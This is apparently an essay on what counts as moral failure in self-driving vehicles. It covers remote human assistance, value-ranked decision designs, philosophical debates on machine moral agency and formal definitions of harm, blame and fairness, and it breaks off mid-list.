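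Operators of driverless vehicles already employ remote staff to help with difficult situations. In a letter to the US senator Edward Markey, Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, wrote that its specialists can only give information or advice. If nobody responds, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, much like the fallback in Rakow and colleagues' design. May Mobility described something close to an exit condition in its letter. Its staff can suggest driving choices, or approve ones the vehicle proposes, that may go beyond the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour.

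The main difference is who makes the final decision. Under a VODD, the vehicle hands the decision to a person once it reaches the limit of its scope. At May Mobility, Aurora and Waymo, the software can reject what the person recommends. This protects against dangerous advice, but it means the companies have not handed over the decision as a VODD requires.

Staffing also limits how many decisions remote agents could take on. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that provided over 400,000 rides a week. That amounts to about 11,760 hours of work a week. If each ride produced one moral question, each agent would receive one about every 106 seconds, in addition to existing requests. Waymo's letter to Markey gives the average response time as "a matter of seconds" and adds that the requests are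 not designed to help avoid collisions.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* found that none of the seven companies it covered would disclose how often remote staff intervene, which makes it hard to tell how much spare capacity the staff have. It also found no federal standards for remote assistance. The average one-way transmission delay ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. That is short compared with the time a person needs to understand a question, so faster connections would do little to make moral decisions easier to delegate. Markey urged federal safety officials to investigate the companies' practices in March 2026, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

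Asking a person can also make the outcome worse. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describe a case from Austin, Texas. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and asked remote staff whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No". The vehicle then drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still extended, but there was no crash.

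The vehicle had stopped correctly before it sent the question, and its software did not reject the wrong answer. The question was also factual, so investigators could check the answer against video. A wrong answer to a moral question would be harder to identify, because people might disagree about the right answer.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues argue that people should have authority only over tasks they are able to perform, and responsibility only for tasks they have authority over. A remote worker with a few seconds to judge an unfamiliar street may not be able to do so, but may still be blamed. Designers could give the worker more time by having the vehicle wait somewhere safe, but this delays the passenger and may block other traffic.

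### Choosing between unranked goals

Within its scope, the vehicle has to choose for itself, and a VODD does not specify how it should choose between unranked goals. The motorway example leaves this to "situational judgement". On the 100 km trip, lower emissions could justify driving at 83 km/h, or a shorter travel time could justify 100 km/h.

This freedom lets the vehicle make a series of choices that are each acceptable but together produce a bad trip. Suppose it drives the first 50 km of a 100 km trip at 85 km/h to reduce emissions and the rest at about 121 km/h to save time. It arrives after 60 minutes, just as it would at a steady 100 km/h. But air resistance grows with the square of speed, so the vehicle does about 10% more work against the air and probably produces more emissions.

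Rakow and colleagues suggest using value-informed goal patterns, which set how often a vehicle must meet a goal. For example, environmental concerns might have to take priority over driving efficiency for more than half the distance. On a 100 km trip, the vehicle could satisfy this pattern by driving slowly for 51 km and fast for the other 49, so the pattern would not prevent the problem. They also suggest the vehicle could learn a ranking from user feedback. That is reasonable for comfort, but passengers have a reason to favour travel time over emissions and traffic flow, because other people bear much of the harm.

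In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) propose negotiating such priorities while a system is running. They call the fixed limits set by law and safety requirements "hard ethics". Within these limits, the system would collect people's ethical preferences, update them as circumstances change, and negotiate a compromise when they conflict. Their example is a drone that monitors the environment. More frequent flights provide better data but disturb wildlife and intrude on residents' privacy, and the acceptable balance may depend on the season or the neighbourhood. Designers would specify how the drone learns and revises preferences rather than the preferences themselves.

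In a VODD, the driver already sets the 20% tolerance. Negotiation could go further by letting residents, passengers and a fleet operator agree on how to rank emissions and travel time. It would be more practical before a trip than while overtaking a cyclist, who would have no time to negotiate. Someone would also have to represent people who cannot take part. Autili and colleagues recognise this problem, but they offer a list of research questions and no working method.

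The VODD is also still a proposal. Rakow and colleagues reported no implementation in 2025, and *On the Vision of Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents Through Conflict Sensitivity*, the shorter version in the conference proceedings of July 2026, still calls it a vision. A trial would have to measure how often vehicles hand over decisions unnecessarily, how often they fail to hand over decisions when they should, and whether the people who receive them have time to decide well.

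## Whether a machine can fail morally at all

A trial of a VODD could count how often a vehicle kept a decision that it should have handed over. Whether such a mistake is a moral failure depends on what the phrase means. Suppose a self-driving car overtakes a cyclist with 60 centimetres to spare, and the cyclist falls and breaks a wrist. Someone who says that the car failed morally may mean any of four things:

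- **Malfunction:** Part of the car did not work as its makers intended, and this matters morally because someone got hurt. The camera may have misjudged the distance, for example.
- **Wrongdoing:** The car did something it ought not to have done. The pass may be wrong even if every part worked and the designers had chosen 60 centimetres as the minimum.
- **Blameworthiness:** The car deserves resentment, reproach or punishment for the pass.
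- **Bad character:** The pass reflects a settled disregard for cyclists, so the car would do the same whenever it saved time.

A human driver's attitude toward others often doesn't match how safely they drive on a given occasion. A driver who tries to frighten a cyclist but misjudges the gap and leaves two metres deserves blame, although the cyclist had enough room. A considerate driver may pass too closely on a bad day.

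The dispute is over whether a machine can misbehave or only malfunction. People usually describe a machine's failures as malfunctions. Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, observes that we may get angry with a phone, but on reflection we think it has malfunctioned, not misbehaved. A faulty part can still matter morally. Brey (2014) proposes treating artefacts as "moral factors" rather than moral agents, where a moral factor is any component of a network of people and things that has moral implications.

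### Morality as a threshold

In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Himma (2009) sets out the standard view that anything subject to moral standards is also accountable for its behaviour under them. On this view, a car that cannot deserve blame cannot do wrong. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) reject this link and argue that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility.

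Their argument starts from the idea that a description of a system always leaves things out. They call the set of features that an observer chooses to consider a level of abstraction. At a given level, a system is an agent if it has three properties:

- **Interactivity:** It responds to a stimulus by changing its state, as a car does when it slows down for a cyclist.
- **Autonomy:** It can also change its state without a stimulus.
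- **Adaptability:** It can change the rules by which its state changes, for example by learning from earlier drives.

Suppose two such agents, a human and a machine, are caring for a hospital patient. One kills the patient and the other cures her. An observer who sees only these features cannot tell which one is human. Both can cause good or evil, so Floridi and Sanders count both as moral agents.

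They then define good and evil by a threshold on what the observer can measure. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. If people set the threshold at 1.5 metres from a cyclist, a car that leaves only 1.4 metres is evil, whether it does so once in a million passes or every day. People could instead tolerate a fixed percentage of close passes, but they would have to decide how many cyclists the car may frighten.

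Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *The Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, object that the result depends on the observer. A passenger who sees a car improve from month to month will consider it adaptable, while an engineer who can read the learning program sees a machine following instructions. They argue that, from the designer's point of view, an agent whose table of rules cannot change is not a moral agent, and its designer bears full responsibility for what it does.

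Floridi and Sanders can reply that they never called the machine responsible. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a missing person is the source of something good, but nobody thinks the dog is morally responsible. People can likewise identify a car as the source of a harm and repair it or take it off the road without punishing it. This is a good reply, but it means the three properties have little effect on the verdict. The verdict depends on the threshold, which people have to supply, so a car with fixed software that passes at 60 centimetres violates it just as much as a car that learns.

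### Rules that lead back to people

Several sceptics argue that a machine's conduct is always attributable to the people behind it. Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, starts with the conditions that philosophers usually set for an action: a mental state that includes an intention to act, an outward event, a causal link between the two, an effect on the world, and someone whom the effect can help or harm. Johnson accepts that computers can meet all of these except the first, but argues that they lack the intentions that come from a person's freedom. For Johnson, such an intention explains why, when two people have the same beliefs and desires about a third, only one may pick up a gun and shoot.

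This does not make a computer morally neutral. Johnson's example is a landmine that kills a child years after a war. Nobody meant to kill that child, but someone designed the mine to explode under pressure and someone else buried it. Johnson therefore calls artefacts "moral entities" and argues that people should evaluate their behaviour together with the designer's and the user's.

One objection is that some computer systems, unlike landmines, learn to behave in ways their programmers did not foresee and may not understand. Johnson replies that these systems learn as people programmed them to learn, and that anyone who releases an unpredictable system is taking a risk. Johnson also responds to the suggestion that unpredictable systems might be free, saying we cannot know whether their unpredictability resembles human freedom. That answer supports only uncertainty about whether computers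 can be moral agents on their own, but Johnson concludes that they never can.

Hew (2014), in *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies*, avoids the question of freedom and offers a test instead:

1. Ask who or what supplied the system with its rules.
2. Ask the same about each supplier, and keep going.
3. If every line of suppliers ends with humans outside the system, the system is not a moral agent, and those humans hold the responsibility.

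If a machine can fail morally only when it follows rules that don't trace back to people, a mousetrap can't fail morally, because people supplied its only rule. A self-driving car doesn't meet this condition either. Its driving rules may come from a training program, but engineers wrote that program, and training does not change the program itself.

Hew argues that people remain responsible for a machine even if they built it indirectly, for instance by building a machine that builds a machine. A mousetrap is the same mousetrap however many machines helped to make it. If enough intermediate machines could excuse its makers, they could escape responsibility just by lengthening the production line.

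The harder problem for Hew is that people don't invent all their own rules either, but get some from parents, teachers and evolution. Hew responds by counting an adult in her "right mind" as one of the suppliers of her own rules, so tracing the rules back through their suppliers keeps returning to her without end. But this assumes that a person who revises what she was taught supplies her own rules and a machine that revises its training does not, which a defender of machines would want shown.

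Other sceptics say the difference is that a machine has a designer. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, argues that a machine may choose its actions, but its designers have already determined the beliefs and desires behind the choice. According to *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), even a robot with every capacity that moral agency requires would lack autonomy because of its history. This has the strange consequence that a manufactured exact copy of a responsible adult would be responsible for nothing, at least at first, even though it would reason in the same way as the original in every situation.

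Sharkey (2017), in *Can robots be responsible moral agents?*, adds a biological argument. Mammals feel pain and anxiety, and their concern for themselves extends to their young and then to others. A robot does not suffer if someone removes one of its wheels, so it has no such concern to extend. Danaher (2019), in *Should we create artificial moral agents?*, thinks the biology is a distraction and that the argument depends on emotions such as empathy, shame and regret, and on the assumption that only living things can have them. Sharkey admits that it is hard to rule out a robot that people raise to be moral, but in 2017 saw no convincing example of a robot with a general understanding of right and wrong. Language models have since learned to discuss moral problems at length, which weakens Sharkey's point about understanding but not the argument about concern for others.

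### The option of acting immorally

In *Do androids dream of normative endorsement?*, Podschwadek (2017) approaches the question from the side of praise. Suppose a colleague is blocking a doorway and a service robot has a taser. The robot may hold three beliefs:

- Using the taser would clear the doorway.
- Using the taser would be morally wrong.
- It is right to let the second belief override the first.

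Podschwadek calls the third belief endorsement. A robot that holds back only to avoid being dismantled behaves correctly but deserves no moral praise. To deserve praise, it must accept the moral rule as a reason in itself and be able to stop accepting it. A clever robot might even have reason to stop, because moral rules are incomplete and sometimes conflict.

One objection is that hardly anyone reasons like this, since most people follow moral rules out of habit. Podschwadek replies that people could question their habits, even if they seldom do. A second objection is that the argument requires a mysterious kind of free will. Podschwadek answers that it requires only the ability to revise one's reasons, and that this ability may be part of a chain of causes.

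If Podschwadek is right, engineers have little reason to want a blameworthy car. Dennis and colleagues proved that their agent always chooses the plan it believes to be the least unethical. The more complete such a guarantee becomes, the less able the agent is to reject its moral rules, and the less praise it can deserve. Podschwadek argues that a machine that can only follow its moral rules is good in the way a sharp knife is good. Podschwadek also excludes today's self-driving cars from the discussion because they cannot reflect on their programming and decide to act differently.

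### Responding to moral reasons

In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) sets two main conditions for moral agency. The agent must be able to respond adequately to moral reasons, and it must generally be responsible for what it does. Gudmunsen thinks that machines could in principle meet both conditions but that none does yet. A machine that looks up what people would judge right may respond to moral reasons, but it defers to their judgement. A machine designed in the usual way is not autonomous enough to be responsible. Gudmunsen's suggested solution is to let artificial agents evolve.

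Gudmunsen does not make consciousness a condition of moral agency, because people competently judge who is a moral agent without knowing who is conscious. But people can use a concept well without being able to check what it depends on, as they did when they recognised gold long before anyone knew about atomic numbers. Gudmunsen responds by restricting the argument to non-humans, where there may be no definite fact about consciousness. Even so, people may be sure that a crab is not a moral agent because it obviously lacks other abilities, and this would not show that consciousness is unnecessary. Tollon goes further and argues that some machines already are, or soon will be, moral agents, since nobody can inspect the inner states of other humans either.

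Responding to reasons in this sense requires more than meeting the tracking condition in Suryana and colleagues' work. A car could meet that condition by giving nervous cyclists more room without understanding why their nervousness matters.

### When the best choice still wrongs someone

Even if a machine could be a full moral agent, it would not always be clear when it had failed morally, because philosophers disagree about when humans have. Suppose a car's brakes fail on a hill and it must hit one of two cyclists, so it hits the one it will injure less. The car had no better option, but the injured cyclist may still have a complaint.

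Bernard Williams argued in *Ethical Consistency* (1965) that a duty does not disappear when another duty outweighs it. People drop a belief when they find evidence against it, but when they break one promise to keep a more important one, they reasonably regret it and try to make amends. Philosophers call what is left over a moral remainder.

Opponents appeal to the principle that "ought" implies "can", which means that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. The argument against dilemmas runs as follows:

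1. The car ought to spare the first cyclist, and it ought to spare the second.
2. If it ought to do each, it ought to do both.
3. If it ought to do both, it can do both.
4. But it cannot do both.

At least one of these steps must be rejected. People who deny that moral dilemmas exist reject the first and say that the car's only real duty was to cause the lesser injury. Williams rejected the second. In *Moral Failure* (2015), Lisa Tessman rejects the third for some requirements, arguing that certain moral demands are non-negotiable and remain binding even when nobody can meet them, so moral failure is sometimes unavoidable.

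In *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980), Ruth Barcan Marcus argued that moral dilemmas don't prove that the rules behind them are inconsistent. She imagined a card game in which black cards beat red ones and high cards beat low ones. The rules conflict when a red ace meets a black two, but the players might never turn over such a pair. In her view, rules are consistent if people could follow all of them in some possible circumstances. She concluded that people should arrange their lives and institutions so that conflicts seldom arise. This advice suits engineers well, since they can fit a second braking system before a car goes on the road.

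Someone can owe amends without having done wrong. Joel Feinberg described a hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard and burns the furniture for warmth. The hiker was entitled to do this but still owes the owner compensation. Likewise, the injured cyclist could be owed money and an explanation even if the car did nothing wrong. The distinction affects how investigators interpret the event, because if Tessman is right, a car can fail morally even when its designers could not have given it a better choice in that moment.

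### What the car knew

Frank Jackson, one of the philosophers behind the example of the two skiers, also described a doctor with three drugs. The first will relieve a patient's skin complaint but not cure it. One of the others will cure the complaint and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. The doctor should prescribe the first drug, despite knowing that it is not the best of the three.

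A car can face the same kind of choice. Suppose a lorry has broken down in the middle of a wide road, and the car could pass it on either side. A child is crouching behind the lorry on one side, but the car's sensors show only that someone is there, not which side they are on. Waiting would delay the passenger by a minute. The best action given all the facts is to pass slowly on the empty side, but the car should wait given the evidence it has. Philosophers call these the objective and the subjective "ought". If moral failure were defined using only the objective "ought", the car would fail morally by waiting.

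Using only the subjective "ought" is no better. Rakow and colleagues' prototype overtakes cyclists too closely because it has no information about their discomfort. Judged by the evidence it has, it does nothing wrong, so a manufacturer could make its cars blameless by fitting worse sensors. It is more sensible to judge a car by the evidence it should have had. People then have to decide which sensors and studies of cyclists they can reasonably demand, which is a question about the manufacturer's conduct more than the car's.

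### Luck and identical cars

Thomas Nagel's essay *Moral Luck* considers a driver who neglected to have the brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and the driver cannot stop, people will blame the driver far more than if the road had been empty, although the neglect is the same. Williams, who introduced the term "moral luck", discussed a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. This driver will feel a kind of regret that a bystander will not, and people would think less of him if he felt nothing.

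Some philosophers deny that luck can affect how much blame a person deserves. They say that an accident only draws attention to a driver's neglect, or that the unlucky driver was probably a little more careless than other drivers. With a fleet, investigators can check the second explanation. Suppose 10,000 cars run the same software and all pass cyclists at 80 centimetres. One cyclist wobbles and falls under a car. If the cars were in the same condition and had the same information, the car involved was no more careless than the other 9,999.

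It therefore makes sense to assess the software and the event separately. The fault lies in a policy that every car followed, and it existed before anyone was hurt. The injury determines who needs medical care and compensation. An investigation that starts only after an injury will miss the same fault in a fleet that has so far avoided injuries by luck.

### Gaps in responsibility and misplaced blame

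Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines create a problem for the usual practice of holding people responsible. He held that people are responsible for a machine only if they can know and control what it will do. If a machine changes its rules during use, its maker cannot fully know or control what it will do. It would be unfair to blame the maker, and it makes no sense to blame the machine, so nobody is responsible.

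Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). If such a weapon commits a war crime, the programmer may not have been able to predict it, the commanding officer may not have been able to prevent it, and nobody can punish a machine that cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using these weapons would be unethical.

Hew accepts that learning machines are unpredictable but denies that this creates a gap in responsibility, because those who choose to build or use an unpredictable machine are responsible for that choice. This is a good reason to blame a company that releases a car after careless testing. The argument is weaker if the company tested thoroughly, the risk was reasonable and the car still hurt someone, since choosing a risk does not necessarily make the company blameworthy for the injury. Human drivers also have accidents for which nobody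 is to blame, so the lack of a culprit does not always mean that something has gone wrong.

Much also depends on why people want someone held responsible. An insurer can compensate the victims of an accident that was nobody's fault, and someone can have a duty to explain what happened and repair the software without deserving punishment. Champagne and Tonkens proposed in 2012 that a person of high standing could agree in advance to answer for whatever a machine does, in return for social prestige. This would give victims someone to turn to, but agreeing to take the blame does not make a person guilty. People who want to see a wrongdoer punished may therefore still find no one who deserves it.

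People can also blame the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish's 2019 article "Moral Crumple Zones" describes how this happens with automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the human operator nearest to an automated system may similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and its makers. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, suddenly in control, stalled the aircraft. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes, although automation had left them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

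The school bus incident in Austin could easily lead to the same mistake, because the simplest fact to report is that the remote agent in Michigan gave the wrong answer. But Waymo designed the system that sent the agent the question and then acted on the answer. Experiments on how the public assigns blame can measure how often people make this kind of mistake, but they cannot show who deserves the blame.

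### Failures that need no machine to blame

Blameworthiness is the only sense of moral failure that requires a machine that can deserve blame, so if the sceptics are right, no self-driving car can fail in that sense. Gudmunsen thinks that artificial moral agents are possible in principle but that none exists yet. Podschwadek finds them conceivable, takes no position on whether anyone will ever build one, and does not count today's self-driving cars among them. Tollon is more willing to count them. Investigators can examine a close pass without settling this disagreement.

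A malfunction needs only a purpose, a departure from it, and a person for whom the departure matters. Engineers already look for such faults.

The claim that a car did wrong is more controversial, because on the standard view only an accountable being can do wrong. But saying "The car ought not to have passed at 60 centimetres" need not make the car accountable. It can mean that nobody should put a car on the road that passes like that in those conditions. The car's conduct then falls short of a moral standard, and the people who build, approve and operate the car have a duty to meet that standard. This is close to Floridi and Sanders' threshold, but without the claim that the machine is a moral agent. On this reading, the car can also fall short without anyone being to blame, if its makers did everything that anyone could reasonably ask.

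Bad character has two senses. In the full sense, it includes not caring about people, and a car that cannot care about anyone cannot be callous. In a thinner sense, it is a stable pattern of choices, which a car can have. For example, a car might leave cyclists 1.5 metres when it is early but 80 centimetres when it is late. Engineers can find this pattern by changing only the arrival time in a simulation, then correct it in every car that runs the software, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

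Rakow and colleagues' question about when an agent has failed morally can therefore have a useful answer without a theory of machine minds. The answer still has to specify the standard for judging the car, the evidence the car should have had, and how to judge cases where every option was bad. Formal definitions of blame and harm are attempts to make some of these choices precise enough to compute.

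## Possible tests for moral failure

There are at least five ways to define moral failure for a self-driving vehicle. The vehicle might fail morally if it breaks its specification, causes harm, makes a blameworthy choice, gives no weight to an affected person's reasons, or neglects a value too often. These tests give different results in the following four invented cases.

- **The frightening pass.** A car passes a cyclist legally, at 30 mph and with 1.5 metres to spare, on a road with a stone wall on the cyclist's side. Hemmed in between the car and the wall, the cyclist panics and stops, unhurt. The software takes no account of walls or fear. The car passes cyclists this way on every walled road, and these passes make up 4% of its total.
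- **The dog.** A dog runs into the road. The car can brake in its lane, which will probably kill the dog, or swerve in front of an oncoming car. It brakes and kills the dog, the first animal it has hit.
- **The missed pedestrian.** A pedestrian in dark clothes steps onto an unlit road at night. The sensors register nothing, and the car breaks the pedestrian's leg.
- **The ambulance.** The designers ranked keeping off the pavement above making way for emergency vehicles. An ambulance comes up behind the car on a narrow street with an empty pavement. The car stays on the road, as the ranking requires, and the delay leaves the patient with lasting damage. The car has made way for 58 of the 60 emergency vehicles it has met. Both times it failed to, it would have had to use the pavement.

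### Breaking the specification

One test is whether the car violated its specification, the written description of what engineers want it to do. This is the easiest test to apply because engineers already have methods for checking whether a car meets its specification. Only the car that hit the pedestrian can fail this test. It fails if the specification requires braking for every pedestrian in its path, but not if the specification requires braking only for pedestrians its sensors detect.

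The test would work well if specifications captured everything their designers wanted. Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), whose paper has the same main title as the later *Mind the Gaps* on the Highway Code, explain why they do not. They use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do, which is partly unspoken, and what its specification explicitly requires. The gap has three causes:

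- **The surroundings:** City streets present too many situations to list, and people will change their behaviour as automated vehicles become common.
- **The system itself:** A program that has learned to recognise objects may give a shape an 83% chance of being a pedestrian in one video frame and 26% in the next, even though the two frames look almost identical to a person.
- **The transfer of decisions:** Human drivers use their judgement when rules fit a situation badly, for example by crossing a solid line to get round an obstacle. Without a driver, the specification has to cover such situations too.

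Machine learning does not close the gap between what engineers intend and what they can specify. Engineers can train a system on examples, but they must then show that the learned behaviour matches an intention they were unable to write down. They can narrow the gap by restricting vehicles to well-mapped areas, adding sensors to cross-check readings, or keeping a human supervisor, but these measures make the vehicle less useful or more expensive. Burton and colleagues expect engineers to keep amending specifications after vehicles are on the road.

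The frightening pass shows this gap. The designers wanted cyclists to feel safe and specified a passing distance of 1.5 metres, but they did not think of walls. The car met its specification and still treated the cyclist badly.

Judging a car by its designers' intentions would count the frightening pass as a moral failure, but might not count the ambulance case as one. If the designers meant the pavement to take priority, the car did what they intended, but their intention was wrong.

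### Causing harm

A second test looks at what happened to people. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, give each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 for the person concerned, and set a default utility that represents what the person could reasonably expect. An action harms the person if two conditions hold:

- **H1:** The person's utility in the actual outcome is below the default.
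- **H2:** Taking this action rather than some alternative caused the actual outcome rather than a better one.

The harm is strict if a third condition also holds:

- **H3:** The person would have been at least as well off if the agent had taken that alternative.

H2 and H3 can differ when one event prevents another. In the paper's main example, a self-driving car is 8 seconds from hitting a stationary vehicle. The system allows drivers 10 seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence without alerting its driver, Bob. The crash into the fence injures Bob, and his utility is 0.5. It would have been 0 if the car had hit the vehicle and 1 if he had not been injured.

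If the default is no injury, H1 holds. To check H2, Beckers and colleagues imagine that the car had not steered into the fence, but keep fixed the fact that it never hit the stationary vehicle. Bob would then have been unhurt, so steering into the fence caused his injury. Fixing a fact in this way also gives the right answer in other cases. For example, if a man dies of a heart attack just before a cannonball would have killed him, the heart attack still caused his death.

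H3 holds no facts fixed. If the car had done nothing, it would have hit the vehicle and Bob would have been worse off, so the harm was not strict. The manufacturer can therefore admit that the car harmed Bob but argue that the harm was justified. Bob answers that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered around the vehicle. If he is right, and the model includes alerting him as a possible action, the harm was strict. The definition shows that the two sides disagree about which actions the car should have had available, but it does not settle that dispute.

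The default matters just as much. Beckers and colleagues point out that a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one. Likewise, the frightening pass harmed the cyclist if the default is a calm ride, but not if the default is only arriving uninjured.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, object that the definition is too permissive, because it counts an action as harmful if any choice of fixed facts makes it come out as harmful. Their own definition compares what the agent did with a default action. Beckers and colleagues reply that an agent who takes the default action can then never do harm. For example, a doctor who followed clinical guidelines would not have harmed a patient who had a terrible and very rare allergic reaction to the medicine. Likewise, if a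 car's default action is whatever its specification requires, a car that meets its specification cannot harm anyone, so the harm test cannot detect any failure that the specification test misses.

### Making a blameworthy choice

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, measure how much an agent's choice raised the probability of a bad outcome, and reduce the blame if avoiding that outcome would have been costly. For an action a, an alternative a′ and a bad outcome φ, the increase in probability is

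δ = max(0, P(φ if a) − P(φ if a′))

If c is the cost of an action, the degree of blameworthiness relative to that alternative is

δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

The number N must be larger than the cost of any available action, and the larger it is, the less cost matters. The formula includes cost because people do not usually blame someone for refusing to die to save another person. The blame for the action is the highest value the formula gives for any alternative.

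Suppose the pass had a 70% chance of frightening the cyclist, cost is measured in seconds of delay, and N is 100.

| Alternative | Chance of frightening the cyclist | δ | Extra delay | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay well back until the wall ends | 10% | 0.6 | 60 s | 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.24 |
| Pass at 15 mph | 20% | 0.5 | 5 s | 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 |

The car's blame is 0.475. Staying back would have protected the cyclist slightly better, but the car is more to blame for not slowing down than for not staying back, because slowing down would have had so little downside. The choice of N makes only a modest difference here, since any permitted value gives a blame between about 0.46 and 0.6.

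The choice of probabilities makes a much bigger difference. The car's software does not represent fear, so by its own estimates no action could frighten anyone, and the blame is zero. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner argue against always using the agent's own estimates, because a drunk driver may sincerely believe that an accident is unlikely, and a doctor who did not read the warnings may sincerely believe that a drug is safe. For the doctor, they recommend using the probabilities the doctor would have had after reading the warnings. For a car, these could be the probabilities its makers would have found by asking cyclists.

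The formula gives the blame for only one outcome of a choice. Suppose the car brakes, which gives the dog a 90% chance of dying, when swerving would have given it a 10% chance. The car's blame for the dog's death is 0.8 if the danger to the people in the oncoming car does not count as a cost of swerving. If that danger counts as a cost of 95 out of 100, the blame falls to 0.04. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave the choice of cost variables partly to whoever builds the model. They treat intention separately from blame. The car did not intend to kill the dog, because it would have braked even if the dog had been certain to escape.

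The formula also ignores how bad the outcome is. Suppose the makers' tests imply that, on an unlit road, the car has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting an unseen pedestrian at 30 mph and a 1 in 100,000 chance at 20 mph. The blame for driving at 30 is then at most 0.00009, about 1/5,000 of the blame for frightening the cyclist. Yet the injury can matter more than the fright, even though it is much less likely. A test based on the formula therefore needs a lower threshold for worse outcomes.

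Applying the formula to a whole fleet can produce odd results. If cars drive such a road 10,000 times, the chance of hitting at least one pedestrian is 63% at 30 mph and 10% at 20 mph, so the blame for choosing 30 mph is about 0.54 before any reduction for cost. With a million drives, the fleet is almost certain to hit someone at either speed, so the blame falls to nearly zero, even though the cars would injure about 100 people at 30 mph and about 10 at 20 mph. The formula works better if each injury counts as a separate outcome.

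A similar problem arises when several agents contribute to the same harm. Suppose two cars block the ambulance, one behind the other, and each predicts that the other will stay put. Neither can clear the way alone, so neither is to blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss fishermen who together exhaust a fishery, and suggest treating the group as a single agent. This makes good sense for cars that run the same software.

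Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, proposes instead that an agent is responsible for an outcome if its action caused the outcome and it believed that another action would have let it avoid responsibility. The agent should first minimise the probability of the outcome and then, if possible, the probability of causing it. Under this test, both cars in front of the ambulance would be responsible, because each could have moved. But a car could also avoid responsibility by mounting the pavement, even if this did not help the patient.

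Under Beckers' two conditions, an agent can cause harm without being to blame for it. A train driver whose train hits a car that crossed the line illegally has caused a death but could not have known it would happen. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure, an agent can also be to blame when no harm results. The measure depends only on what was likely before the action, so the blame for the pass is still 0.475 if the cyclist turns out to be fearless and nobody suffers.

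### Giving no weight to someone's reasons

A fourth test could be based on the tracking condition, which Suryana and colleagues turned into a score. Under this test, an agent fails morally if someone it affects has a relevant reason that could never change what the agent does.

The car that frightened the cyclist while passing fails this test, because it would drive the same way if there were a wall or the cyclist were more nervous. It would fail even if it happened to leave enough room on most roads.

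The test catches only complete neglect, so a car could pass by giving the cyclist's fear a weight of one in a million. A strict ranking raises a related problem. The car in the ambulance case has a rule for emergency vehicles and obeys it when there is room on the road. But when making way would require using the pavement, the patient's condition makes no difference, however serious. The car therefore passes if engineers assess all its driving, but fails if they assess only streets where the two rules conflict.

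### Neglecting a value too often

The other tests can judge a single event, but some values do not have to come first every time. A car may sometimes put its passenger's time ahead of the environment, and calling each instance a moral failure would be odd. But if it always does so, it seems to place no real value on the environment. This is why Rakow and colleagues ask how often a car may disregard the goals of agent E, which represent its obligations. Their value-informed goal patterns give an approximate answer, such as putting the environment ahead of driving efficiency for more than half the distance.

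A car can put the environment first for most of a 100-kilometre trip and still neglect most of the people who live along the route. Suppose it drives gently for 51 kilometres of empty motorway, where 10 people live beside each kilometre, and then drives fast through 49 kilometres of towns, where 1,000 people live beside each. The fast driving exposes 49,000 people to extra noise and fumes, while the gentle driving spares only 510, about 1% of those living along the route.

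Whether a total is a reasonable measure depends on the value. A kilogram of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever the car emits it, so total emissions are a reasonable measure of the car's effect on the climate. Noise, fumes and fear affect particular people in particular places, so less noise on a motorway doesn't help someone who lives beside a noisy street.

van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, make a similar point about robots that keep learning. They argue that full alignment with human values is impossible, so people have to decide which remaining risks are acceptable. A risk is acceptable only if it is limited, if its imposition can be publicly justified, and if people can revise the assessment later. The likelihood and severity of harm are not enough to show that a risk is limited. It also matters how many people bear it, how vulnerable they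 are, whether the effects are reversible, and whether small risks add up. A frequent failure may be tolerable if its effects are contained and easy to repair, while even a low risk can be unfair if the same few people bear all of it. van Lier and colleagues would therefore have reason to reject the 51-kilometre trip, even though it satisfies the pattern.

### Checking more often than at the end

Neglect can also be concentrated in time. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, compare two ways of sending 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. In one, each country gets 10,000 doses a month. In the other, the first country gets 20,000 a month for two months while the second gets nothing, and then they swap. Both countries end up with 40,000 doses, but one has had to wait two months for its first. The researchers distinguish four times at which to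 assess fairness:

- **Long-term:** only at the end.
- **Periodic:** at regular intervals.
- **Anytime:** at every step.
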